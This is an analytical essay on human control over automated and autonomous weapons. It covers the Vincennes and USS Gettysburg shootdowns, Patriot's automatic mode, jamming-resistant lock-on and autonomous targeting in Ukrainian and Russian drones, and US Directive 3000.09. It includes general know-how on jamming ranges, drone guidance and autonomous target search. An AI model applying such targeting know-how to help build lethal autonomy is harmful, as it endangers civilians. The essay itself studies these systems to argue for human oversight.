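Fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes made a similar mistake without using the automatic mode. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's recordings.

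The radar detected the airliner at about 06:47 UTC, 47 nautical miles away. A crewman then picked up a military identification signal and reported an F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. His equipment was still receiving signals from that area because its range setting followed the airliner only when he moved it by hand. Another sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

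The captain, Will Rogers, had said he would fire at 20 miles. When the aircraft reached that distance, he waited because it was giving off no radar signals. It did not answer repeated warnings. In the last half-minute before he decided, a crew member reported that it was descending towards the ship. Aegis had recorded a steady climb, and the crew's consoles showed the correct altitude. The senior air-defence officer passed on the report without looking at his console.

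At 06:54:05, Rogers turned the firing key. The missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that. All 290 people on board died.

Navy medical specialists called the altitude error "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject evidence that does not fit. The crew had been warned of a possible Iranian attack that weekend, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots with one gun jammed. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct report would have changed the decision, since an attacker could also have been at that height.

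Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's altitude and received a civilian transponder code, but Crowe pointed out that it could not identify the type of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore give the system too much credit when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. An automatic mode might also have fired. Ships in the region were under orders at the time to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a computer following that rule would have started from the same wrong assumption as the crew.

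### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed force in Yemen. Shortly before 2:30 a.m. local time, it mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired a missile at each within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile missed, passing one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

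Several sources of information had failed at once. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between the ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and that the ship's crew believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the identification system was faulty and the sailors on watch did not know it. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

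Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, which was too long for an override to save either jet.

The Navy's investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong given the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) stresses the lack of joint training. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 and has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an identification problem that also affected other ships.

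### What an approval is worth

Rogers had known about the approaching aircraft for about four minutes, and the ship's crew had seven minutes of good radar data. That was plenty of time compared with what a ship has against a fast missile. But Rogers had to rely on what his officers told him, and nobody used the time to check the crucial report.

Human approval is most useful when the person knows something the machine does not, or checks the machine's answer in a different way. Patriot operators in 2003 usually had neither advantage. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters, so the operator mostly saw the same classification that the computer had produced. Even if an operator had approved each of the eleven targets individually, they would have had little reason to reject the two friendly aircraft without further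 information. A quick call to somebody who knew where friendly aircraft were flying might have saved the Tornado.

Such a call takes perhaps 20 seconds, so a crew with a minute can make it but a ship's crew with nine seconds cannot. Waiting can also help even if the crew has no insight to add, since the Tornado would probably have changed course and no longer been classified as an anti-radiation missile. If it had been one, though, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

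Approvals also become less useful when operators must give them often. The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that kept stopping with obscure error messages. Its operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, sometimes dozens of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. A navy that required approval for every routine track could train its crews to approve out of habit too.

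### What changed after 2003

The first change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its controllers' approval. The units did not fire again in that campaign, so there were no more Patriot shootdowns. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission. The restriction therefore protected friendly aircraft by largely giving up missile defence, but the consequences went untested because no more Iraqi missiles came. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept authority over any Patriot shot.

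The Army itself made more modest changes. It added checks to the firing process and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley also reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had said in 2005 that realistic Patriot tests needed simulated friendly aircraft as well as targets.

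Better software might have prevented some of the errors. *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the Vincennes and Patriot cases as failures of software development and procurement. Hawley similarly complains that the military usually sets a system's requirements at the start and tests it with soldiers near the end, when redesign is too expensive.

The board had also urged the Pentagon to fix the identification signals and give returning aircraft safe corridors. Faulty identification on the Gettysburg two decades later suggests that identification problems continued beyond the equipment used in 2003, although the newer faults were different.

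On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew survived. The incident might show whether Patriot has improved, but its cause is disputed. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* describes two explanations, that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot the aircraft down or that a Kuwaiti Patriot did. President Trump later said that Patriots were responsible, according to MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait*. Even if he is right, that would not show whether the system was in automatic mode.

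### A small area and narrow criteria

Supporters of automatic missile defence say it is much safer than a weapon that roams in search of targets, because it guards one ship or base, fires only at objects that match narrow criteria, and has a crew beside it. US policy makes an exception for local defence of this kind. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, when people trying to check every shot would be overwhelmed.

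*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains why such limits matter by comparing two weapons that home in on enemy radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both have the same fault, Harpy has far more chances to find something it should not hit. A missile battery is closer to HARM, the safer of the two, in range, but it stays switched on for weeks and carries more than one missile.

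Patriot in 2003 also met the defenders' description. It guarded particular places, its criteria covered two kinds of missile, and soldiers sat at the controls. The Tornado matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile closely enough for the unit to fire. The F/A-18 was hit without matching any criteria, because a false track met them and the interceptor found the jet by itself. Narrow criteria limit what the computer will accept as a target, but they cannot guarantee that the target exists or that the missile will hit it.

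The case for automatic mode is therefore strongest where few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. Commanders can partly create those conditions by keeping aircraft away from the battery or using the mode for shorter periods. If the Patriot units in Iraq had switched it on for only ten minutes around each of the nine missile attacks, it would have been active for 90 minutes in 30 days, or about 0.2% of the time, and friendly aircraft would have had little exposure to it. This would have required a prompt warning from a separate sensor, over links that the board found were often poor. It would not help a ship whose first warning is a missile 28 kilometres away.

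## Drones that lose their operators to jamming in Ukraine

The pilot of an attack drone in Ukraine often has minutes to choose a target, while a ship's crew may have only seconds to approve a shot. But jamming tends to cut the radio link just before the drone reaches the target, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the drone will do without its pilot.

Most of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, carry explosives and are steered by a pilot watching their video feed. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that drones caused over 70% of front-line casualties in 2025, up from under 10% in 2022. Both armies have put great effort into jamming them.

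### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. It does not need to be powerful if it is close to the drone, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres from it, the pilot's signal has to travel 100 times as far. The noise is therefore 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's signal at the drone.

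Portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the think tank CSIS. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last 250 metres in nine seconds. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukraine's own drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, especially when the drone descends.

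Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres. Onboard guidance would therefore help against fast vehicles even without jamming.

### What a drone can do without its pilot

The simplest fallback is to abort. The drone lands, crashes or turns back, and the pilot tries again with another one.

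A drone that loses its link can also hold its course. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise mode that keeps altitude, speed and direction constant. This can carry the drone across a jammed strip so that the pilot can take over again on the far side. Cruise mode is little use for the final approach to a moving target, since the lorry travels 125 metres during the drone's last nine seconds.

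The drone has to track the lorry itself to hit it without a link. While the link still works, the pilot finds the target on the video, confirms it and marks it. Software on the drone then steers towards the marked object. If the link survives, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly. Kostiuk and colleagues compare this software to an aircraft's autopilot and say it usually steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

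The pilot chooses the target and when to hand over control, and the software only steers the drone to the target. If the link fails after the handover, the pilot cannot intervene for the rest of the flight.

In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described one such attack. His drone flew 20 kilometres and hit what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said the strike would have been impossible without the guidance.

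In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance became common on FPV drones in 2025. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

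People interviewed by CSIS said onboard guidance raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. They came from several military organisations and from companies, so these figures come partly from manufacturers, and CSIS does not cite mission records for them. CSIS adds that a unit can now often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

These numbers are only roughly consistent. A rise from 15% to 75% is a fivefold improvement, but CSIS calls it three to four times. The gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS says highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance, and Kirichenko (2025) reports that guidance raises this to around 80%. On these figures, guidance would roughly double a good pilot's success rate and help a novice much more.

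Such an improvement is plausible, because pilots lose so many drones in the last few hundred metres. But a hit rate measures only how often drones reach the objects that a person or machine chose, not how often the choice was right.

### From a marked target to the machine's own choice

People can also hand over part of the choice. They might pick a group of targets, or an area and a type of target, and let the drone select the individual object. Or they might launch the drone and let it attack whatever it finds. Here is where the reported cases fall:

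| Case | What people choose | What the machine chooses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian lock-on systems | One target | The path to it | Good: pilots' accounts and a demonstration to CSIS |
| Operation Spiderweb | A group of targets | The path, and perhaps the order of targets | Fair: outside analysis of a well-known attack |
| Ukrainian middle-strike drones | An area and types of equipment | The object to hit | Fair: the Defence Ministry's own account |
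| Russia's V2U | The mission | Reportedly the target and the attack | Limited: mostly Ukrainian military sources |
| Test near Chasiv Yar | An area | Anything it recognises there | Weak: one developer who was not present |

Even when a person marks the target, the software may affect which target is hit. Mex said that he can place his mark from two or three kilometres away and the system will adjust it to a vehicle, using what it has learned about cars and motorcycles. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a Radio Svoboda report from October 2026, quotes an admirer of the technology as saying that the AI can put a square round a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who approves that square is in the loop, but has no more independent information than the Patriot operators had in 2003.

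In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could identify and prioritise targets with their cameras and adjust their flight if they lost the signal. This does not establish how many of the drones used these abilities. The operation was an unusually easy case for delegation because parked aircraft are large, stationary and on military airfields.

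In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes*, Ukraine's Defence Ministry describes a larger role for software. It says operators fly a middle-strike drone to a designated square on the map, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The software recognises military equipment, marks it and steers the drone into a dive. The ministry may exaggerate how well this works, but it has less reason to invent the software's role in choosing the target, because that role seems to conflict with Ukraine's policy that a person must decide to strike.

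### The evidence on V2U

Russia first used the V2U attack drone in February 2025, according to Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* also describes it as choosing its own targets, and reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025.

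Ukraine has a motive to make Russian weapons sound alarming, but it also needs accurate information about them. A recovered drone could show what its software can do, but it would be much harder to tell from the wreckage whether the crew had chosen a target beforehand or let the drone choose one on that flight.

Other specialists are more doubtful that such weapons are in regular use. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, and concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job reliably. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, said Russian operators still choose the target, which the drone then pursues. A developer with Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, said both sides already have the capability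 but do not use it widely. Limited use would reconcile most of these accounts, including the reports on V2U.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, reports appeared that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight during a test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, whose account Kyiv has not confirmed.

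Kokhanovskyy, who was not present, says that a military unit sent ten quadcopters to a chosen section of the front, three to five kilometres away. There they switched to what he calls "Terminator mode" and searched for targets with no radio link and no video. "Everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead," he said, according to Glavnoe.in.ua. The unit then sent piloted drones to check the results, and he says the targets hit included a couple of soldiers and a truck. He says the method never went into wider use.

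Even if the developer's account is entirely accurate, the later flights could confirm only that two soldiers were dead and a truck was damaged, not what killed the soldiers in an area under constant attack or whether a drone had selected them rather than the truck. The test probably happened, since a developer gains little by inventing a one-off trial that his government has good reason to deny, but it is less certain that the drones selected those two people as targets and killed them.

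There may have been an earlier case in Libya. Just Security cites a 2021 United Nations report on Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces and supply convoys there without needing a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

People in the Chasiv Yar test still chose the area, as they do for middle-strike drones, but they reportedly gave up any real limit on what the drones could attack inside it. How much control people keep therefore depends on the size of the area, the types of target, the length of the search and who else might be there.

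### Wrong targets

A lock can be wrong from the start if the pilot misreads a poor picture or the software marks the wrong object. "Jack", who programs AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that recognition becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels wide. A simple tracker that follows contrast can also lose its target in clutter, which is one reason some teams use software trained to distinguish types of object.

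A drone that searches for its own targets can make more kinds of mistake. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed things that human pilots could see. The German company Lancelot Systems says the model it makes identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty.

Mistaking a civilian van for an army lorry can kill a family, which is a worse error than missing a tank and wasting a drone. If 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles use a supply road while a drone is searching it, software that recognises 80% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones would flag 16 military vehicles and 8 civilian ones. A third of the vehicles it flagged would therefore be civilian. On a front-line track with no civilian traffic, the same software would flag no civilian vehicles.

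Middle-strike drones pose a greater risk to civilians than FPV drones do, because more civilians live and drive far behind the front. Friendly fire is a greater danger near the front. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so software that correctly recognises a tank may be unable to determine which side it belongs to.

An enemy can also try to cause mistakes. According to Stepanenko, Russian crews painted their aircraft differently and put tyres on them after Spiderweb, so that the aircraft would look less like the images stored on drones. Russian forces have also painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes. The Defence Ministry says its software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface and heat, but it does not say how often the software succeeds.

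### What can change after the lock

A correct choice of target can become wrong before the drone arrives. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 11 seconds to reach a target it locks onto from 300 metres away, and 36 seconds from a kilometre away. In that time a vehicle can stop beside a group of civilians, or a wounded soldier can stop fighting.

A soldier may also surrender. International humanitarian law forbids attacking someone who has clearly done so, and a pilot with a working link could see raised hands and steer the drone away. Neither CSIS's description of VGI-9 nor the ministry's description of its middle-strike drones mentions any ability to recognise surrender. Software that tracks a shape would probably keep following a soldier who had surrendered.

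The jamming that cut off the pilot would also block an order to abort, so no one can call the drone back. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell either, and often has not seen the target. By that comparison, people keep a good deal of control over a drone that pursues a marked vehicle for 11 seconds after a pilot has looked at it. The comparison is much less reassuring for a drone that searches for twenty minutes.

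Just Security gives an example of how approvals go out of date. A commander sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance drone saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This raises the questions of whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks in the area, and who would be responsible if they hit something else.

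Designers could limit this danger by making the approval expire. If the drone had not reached its target within a set time, it would abandon the attack, much as a rocket's safety computer acts when its position data have been missing for too long. The limit could be a minute for a marked lorry and much longer for a parked bomber. But a time limit would waste some drones, and a drone that abandons its attack still carries explosives and has to come down somewhere safe.

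Small Wars Journal points out that a drone attacking without a link to its operator may leave no video or operator's log, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny. The lack of records would also make it harder for the army to learn from honest mistakes.

### Does jamming force people to delegate?

Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence that jamming does not have to cut off the operator, at least at short range. The drone unrolls a thin cable that carries video and commands, so radio noise cannot disrupt the link and the drone sends out no radio signal for the enemy to detect. The pilot can watch until impact and steer away if the target turns out to be wrong. Kostiuk and colleagues say that Ukraine experimented with these drones from 2022 but struggled to make them in quantity. Russia increased production from November 2024.

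The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Russian cable drones usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports mention 50 or 65. That range is enough for most front-line attacks but not for a strike 200 kilometres behind the front. Each drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight.

A radio that changes frequency can avoid some jamming. Skydio's X2 drone used fixed frequencies and performed badly in Ukraine, so the American company redesigned it. Another American aircraft, Shield AI's V-BAT, used frequency changes and stronger links. It later passed a test against seven jammers at once, though it also carried software that tracked its position without GPS. Better radios suit reconnaissance aircraft that come back, but they are harder to justify on a drone that will explode, especially when a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to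 $100.

Relay drones can carry a signal over a hill and bring its source closer to the target. In the earlier example, with a relay one kilometre away, the jammer's noise is 100 times stronger than the pilot's signal instead of 10,000 times, so a relay is still not enough by itself. CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable, and Kostiuk and colleagues say the enemy easily detects them.

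The army could also accept more aborted missions. Achieving 100 hits takes about 670 drones at a 15% success rate, compared with about 130 at 75%. The extra 540 drones cost money, but the greater problem may be that their pilots have to spend longer near the front while Russian units hunt them. This is a serious objection because Ukraine is short of soldiers.

Jamming is therefore a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a pilot has already marked. It is a much weaker reason to let the drone choose the target, because near the front a pilot can often see the target before the drone enters the jammed area. Long-range attacks are a harder case, since jamming may cover the whole approach and no cable can reach that far. Even then, the army could restrict the drones to targets that people had identified beforehand, such as parked aircraft and fuel depots, though it would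 have to give up some attacks on moving convoys.

Much of the pressure for more autonomy comes from good military reasons to do with staffing, not radio. Walrus wants one operator to be able to attack several targets at once, because Ukraine does not have enough soldiers. AI guidance also cuts the training an operator needs to as little as half an hour.

### Positions in late 2026

Ukraine's official position is that a person must make any decision to strike. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on drones autonomously targeting people in the final stage of an attack, and says officials were discussing with defence companies how to loosen it. The ban appears to be policy rather than law. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine has no legislation on the subject, only a white paper with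 no legal force that aims not to limit military AI.

The policy is also vague about what counts as a decision. The ministry's middle-strike drones comply with it if a person only has to choose a square on the map and a list of vehicle types, but not if a person has to choose each vehicle.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that the goal was battlefield efficiency, not "100% autonomy". In October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

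Some developers want to go much further than lock-on. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told CSIS that his goal is fully autonomous operation. In the company's plan, a pilot would only launch the drone and set a point on the map. The drone would then fly there, drop a bomb and return in radio silence.

One academic called the news from Chasiv Yar horrendous and a theft of human dignity, according to Tom's Hardware. Another concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. Kokhanovskyy's statement that the method never went into wider use is consistent with this conclusion, though the ban could equally explain why it didn't.

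Bondar made a similar practical argument to GZERO Media, saying that human control is "more like a safety measure" for Ukraine because object recognition has sometimes gone wrong. Jack also thinks it is still extremely difficult to build large numbers of drones that can reliably search, decide and attack without supervision. Walrus nevertheless expects their use to increase within 18 months.

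## Rules for weapons that may lose contact with their operators

Ukraine has a policy, but no law, requiring that a person make the decision to strike. The United States has had a written policy since 2012, Directive 3000.09, which binds its armed forces but is not an act of Congress. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

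### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

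A jammed drone that finishes its attack on a lorry the pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous. Its software may track the lorry and steer because a person chose the target. Homing missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. By this definition, the Ukrainian drones sent to a square on the map with a list of vehicle types would be autonomous weapons.

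A weapon is classed as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what people intend it to do. The two can be hard to tell apart. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack, so in practice the drones are semi-autonomous.

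The directive does not apply to mines, to cyber weapons, or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire. The last exemption would probably cover a drone flown through a fibre-optic cable, which makes sense because jamming cannot cut the drone's link to its pilot.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A flexible standard is reasonable for a policy that covers both a ship's gun with seconds to fire and a drone that flies for half an hour. But it gives engineers nothing to measure, and an officer who wants to delegate more to the weapon can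 call almost any level appropriate.

The phrase does not require a human in the loop. The directive sets out how to get permission for a weapon that attacks without anyone approving each target. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces can use it. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop".

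The officials approve a type of weapon, not each mission, so a commander still has to decide where and when to use it. Just Security says there are no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but that the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one.

### The exception for local defence

Systems like Phalanx and Patriot do not need this senior approval if an operator supervises them and they defend a place or vehicle against attacks too urgent or numerous for people to handle one by one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive's original version, allowed this exception for bases and vehicles with people in them, and did not let the weapon select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits the exception to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. Neither wording would have protected the crew of the Tornado that a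 Patriot shot down in 2003, because an aircraft is equipment even with a pilot inside.

The 2023 version also widened the exception. The weapon can now be part of a network, stand some distance from the base it protects, and defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

These additions make the radio link more important. A sailor who supervises a gun from a control room on the same ship does not need one, but someone supervising a gun on an uncrewed boat does. If the enemy jams that link, nobody can stop the gun, but it still counts as "operator-supervised" because the definition depends on how it was designed.

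### The clause about lost communications

The 2012 version required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapons could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Testers could check this by cutting the link and observing what the weapon did.

The 2023 version does not contain this clause, although other provisions have much the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, with or without a link. If it also has an autonomous mode for use under jamming, it generally needs the senior approval. Every weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. A jammed weapon that cannot finish within those limits has to stop, because it cannot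 receive instructions.

The protection is still weaker than it was, because the old clause specified what the weapon had to do when the link failed, whereas under the new text engineers must work this out from general rules and definitions. The directive lists jamming among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, but adds that this does not mean minimising the risk by never attacking. Neither version stops an approved autonomous weapon from choosing targets while out of contact.

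In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days as part of NSPM-11, a memorandum meant to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and war. The update was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it or what it changes.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the department would change its policy too quickly, without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the previous update, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. It surely does, but a drone that reliably recognises tanks can still attack one parked beside a school. Restoring the 2012 clause would improve the policy at little loss of military capability, since a drone that lost contact could still finish attacking a marked target but could not look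 for another.

### When the tanks scatter

The idea of a specific target group can be hard to apply, as in Just Security's example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives.

Suppose a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on ten tanks, which scatter immediately. The swarm takes 20 minutes to arrive. At 15 kilometres an hour, each tank could by then be anywhere within 5 kilometres of where it started, a circle of about 79 square kilometres. If there is also one other tank of the same model for every 8 square kilometres, the circle contains about ten of those. A drone that attacks the first tank of that model it finds has only about an even chance of hitting one that the commander selected. Some of the others may be wrecks or belong to the commander's own side.

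Suppose a reconnaissance drone keeps the formation in view and the tanks scatter only four minutes before the swarm arrives. They can then be at most a kilometre away, so the circle covers about 3 square kilometres. On average it contains 0.4 other tanks, so the chance of hitting a selected tank rises to about 96%.

The directive sets no percentage, but a reasonable test, based on its rule for homing missiles, is whether the operators' procedures made it very likely that the weapon would find only the targets they had selected. By that test, the approval would still cover tanks that scattered four minutes ago, but not tanks that scattered 20 minutes ago. It would also cover any tank that the drones had followed continuously since the commander chose it. Otherwise the swarm is searching an area for any tank of a given model, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive.

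The approval also depended on where the tanks were. A commander who agreed to attack ten tanks on an open road did not consider the risk of attacking one behind a farmhouse with a family inside. An enemy tank is normally a lawful target in either place, but the likely harm to civilians is greater at the farmhouse, and even perfect tracking of the tank does not update the commander's judgment about that harm.

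If the link works, the swarm can send new pictures and an operator can select the tanks again. If the enemy has jammed it, the drones should attack only the tanks that the approval still covers, and only where the surroundings are like those the commander considered.

### How much control an advance approval gives

Tanks often scatter when threatened, so the commander could have planned for it. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt suggests that commanders do this by writing an "advance control directive", much as a patient writes an advance care directive to tell doctors what treatment to give if the patient later cannot speak. The commander's directive would cover situations that move too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay attentive. For the swarm, it might allow drones to pursue scattered tanks for up to ten minutes and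 two kilometres, but not to attack within 300 metres of a building.

Instructions set in advance can give real control, and sometimes better control than live approval, because an officer with a day to prepare, a good map and a lawyer can consider more than an operator with ten seconds and a blurred picture. The weakness is that nobody can interpret the instructions for a jammed drone when they do not quite fit the situation, as a doctor can for a patient. The instructions therefore have to make the drone stop whenever they do not clearly apply.

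*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets a more demanding standard. Under its "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under its "tracing" condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

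Neither condition requires a radio link. Suppose the commander would call off an attack if an ambulance stopped beside the tank. A jammed drone still tracks that reason if it recognises the ambulance and turns away. If it can recognise only tanks, it does not track the reason, even though anyone can trace its attack to the commander who signed the order. By this standard, Wood's thermostat, which kept the rooms cold when a visiting colleague fell ill, was probably not under full control, because it could not respond to the owner's reason for wanting more heat.

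Nobody can program every reason a commander might have for aborting an attack. Engineers would have to turn the important ones into a list of conditions, and software that has trouble telling a tank from a decoy will fail to recognise some of those conditions. Checking whether a weapon tracks its commander's reasons is therefore more useful as a way to find gaps in the weapon's limits than as a pass-or-fail test.

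A common objection to delegation is that commanders become responsible for outcomes they did not decide. If a drone swarm hits a farmhouse, the commander may be blamed for an attack they would have refused to approve, or may escape blame because the weapon selected the target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that a person always makes the decision to attack, even when others describe the machine as deciding. People must judge whether the attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment.

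Commanders have always answered for some things they did not choose, such as their soldiers' mistakes. But a soldier, unlike a drone, can notice a farmhouse, question the order and explain what happened. With a drone, it seems fairest to hold commanders responsible for the limits they set and for obvious limits they failed to set. When the drone reaches a limit, a person should have to review the attack before it continues.

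If every drone that loses its link has to wait for human review, the enemy can stop an attack with a jammer. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that the United States must consider what its adversaries are doing. An enemy that lets its own drones continue without a link could destroy targets while American drones wait.

This argument is strong when a ship has nine seconds to stop a missile, or when a drone is seconds away from a lorry its pilot has marked. It is much weaker for the scattered tanks. They may escape this attack, but another swarm can often look for them later, and meanwhile they are no longer advancing together. A sensible rule would require more human judgment when there is more time for it. The exception for local defence already works roughly this way, because it covers only attacks that are urgent or overwhelming.

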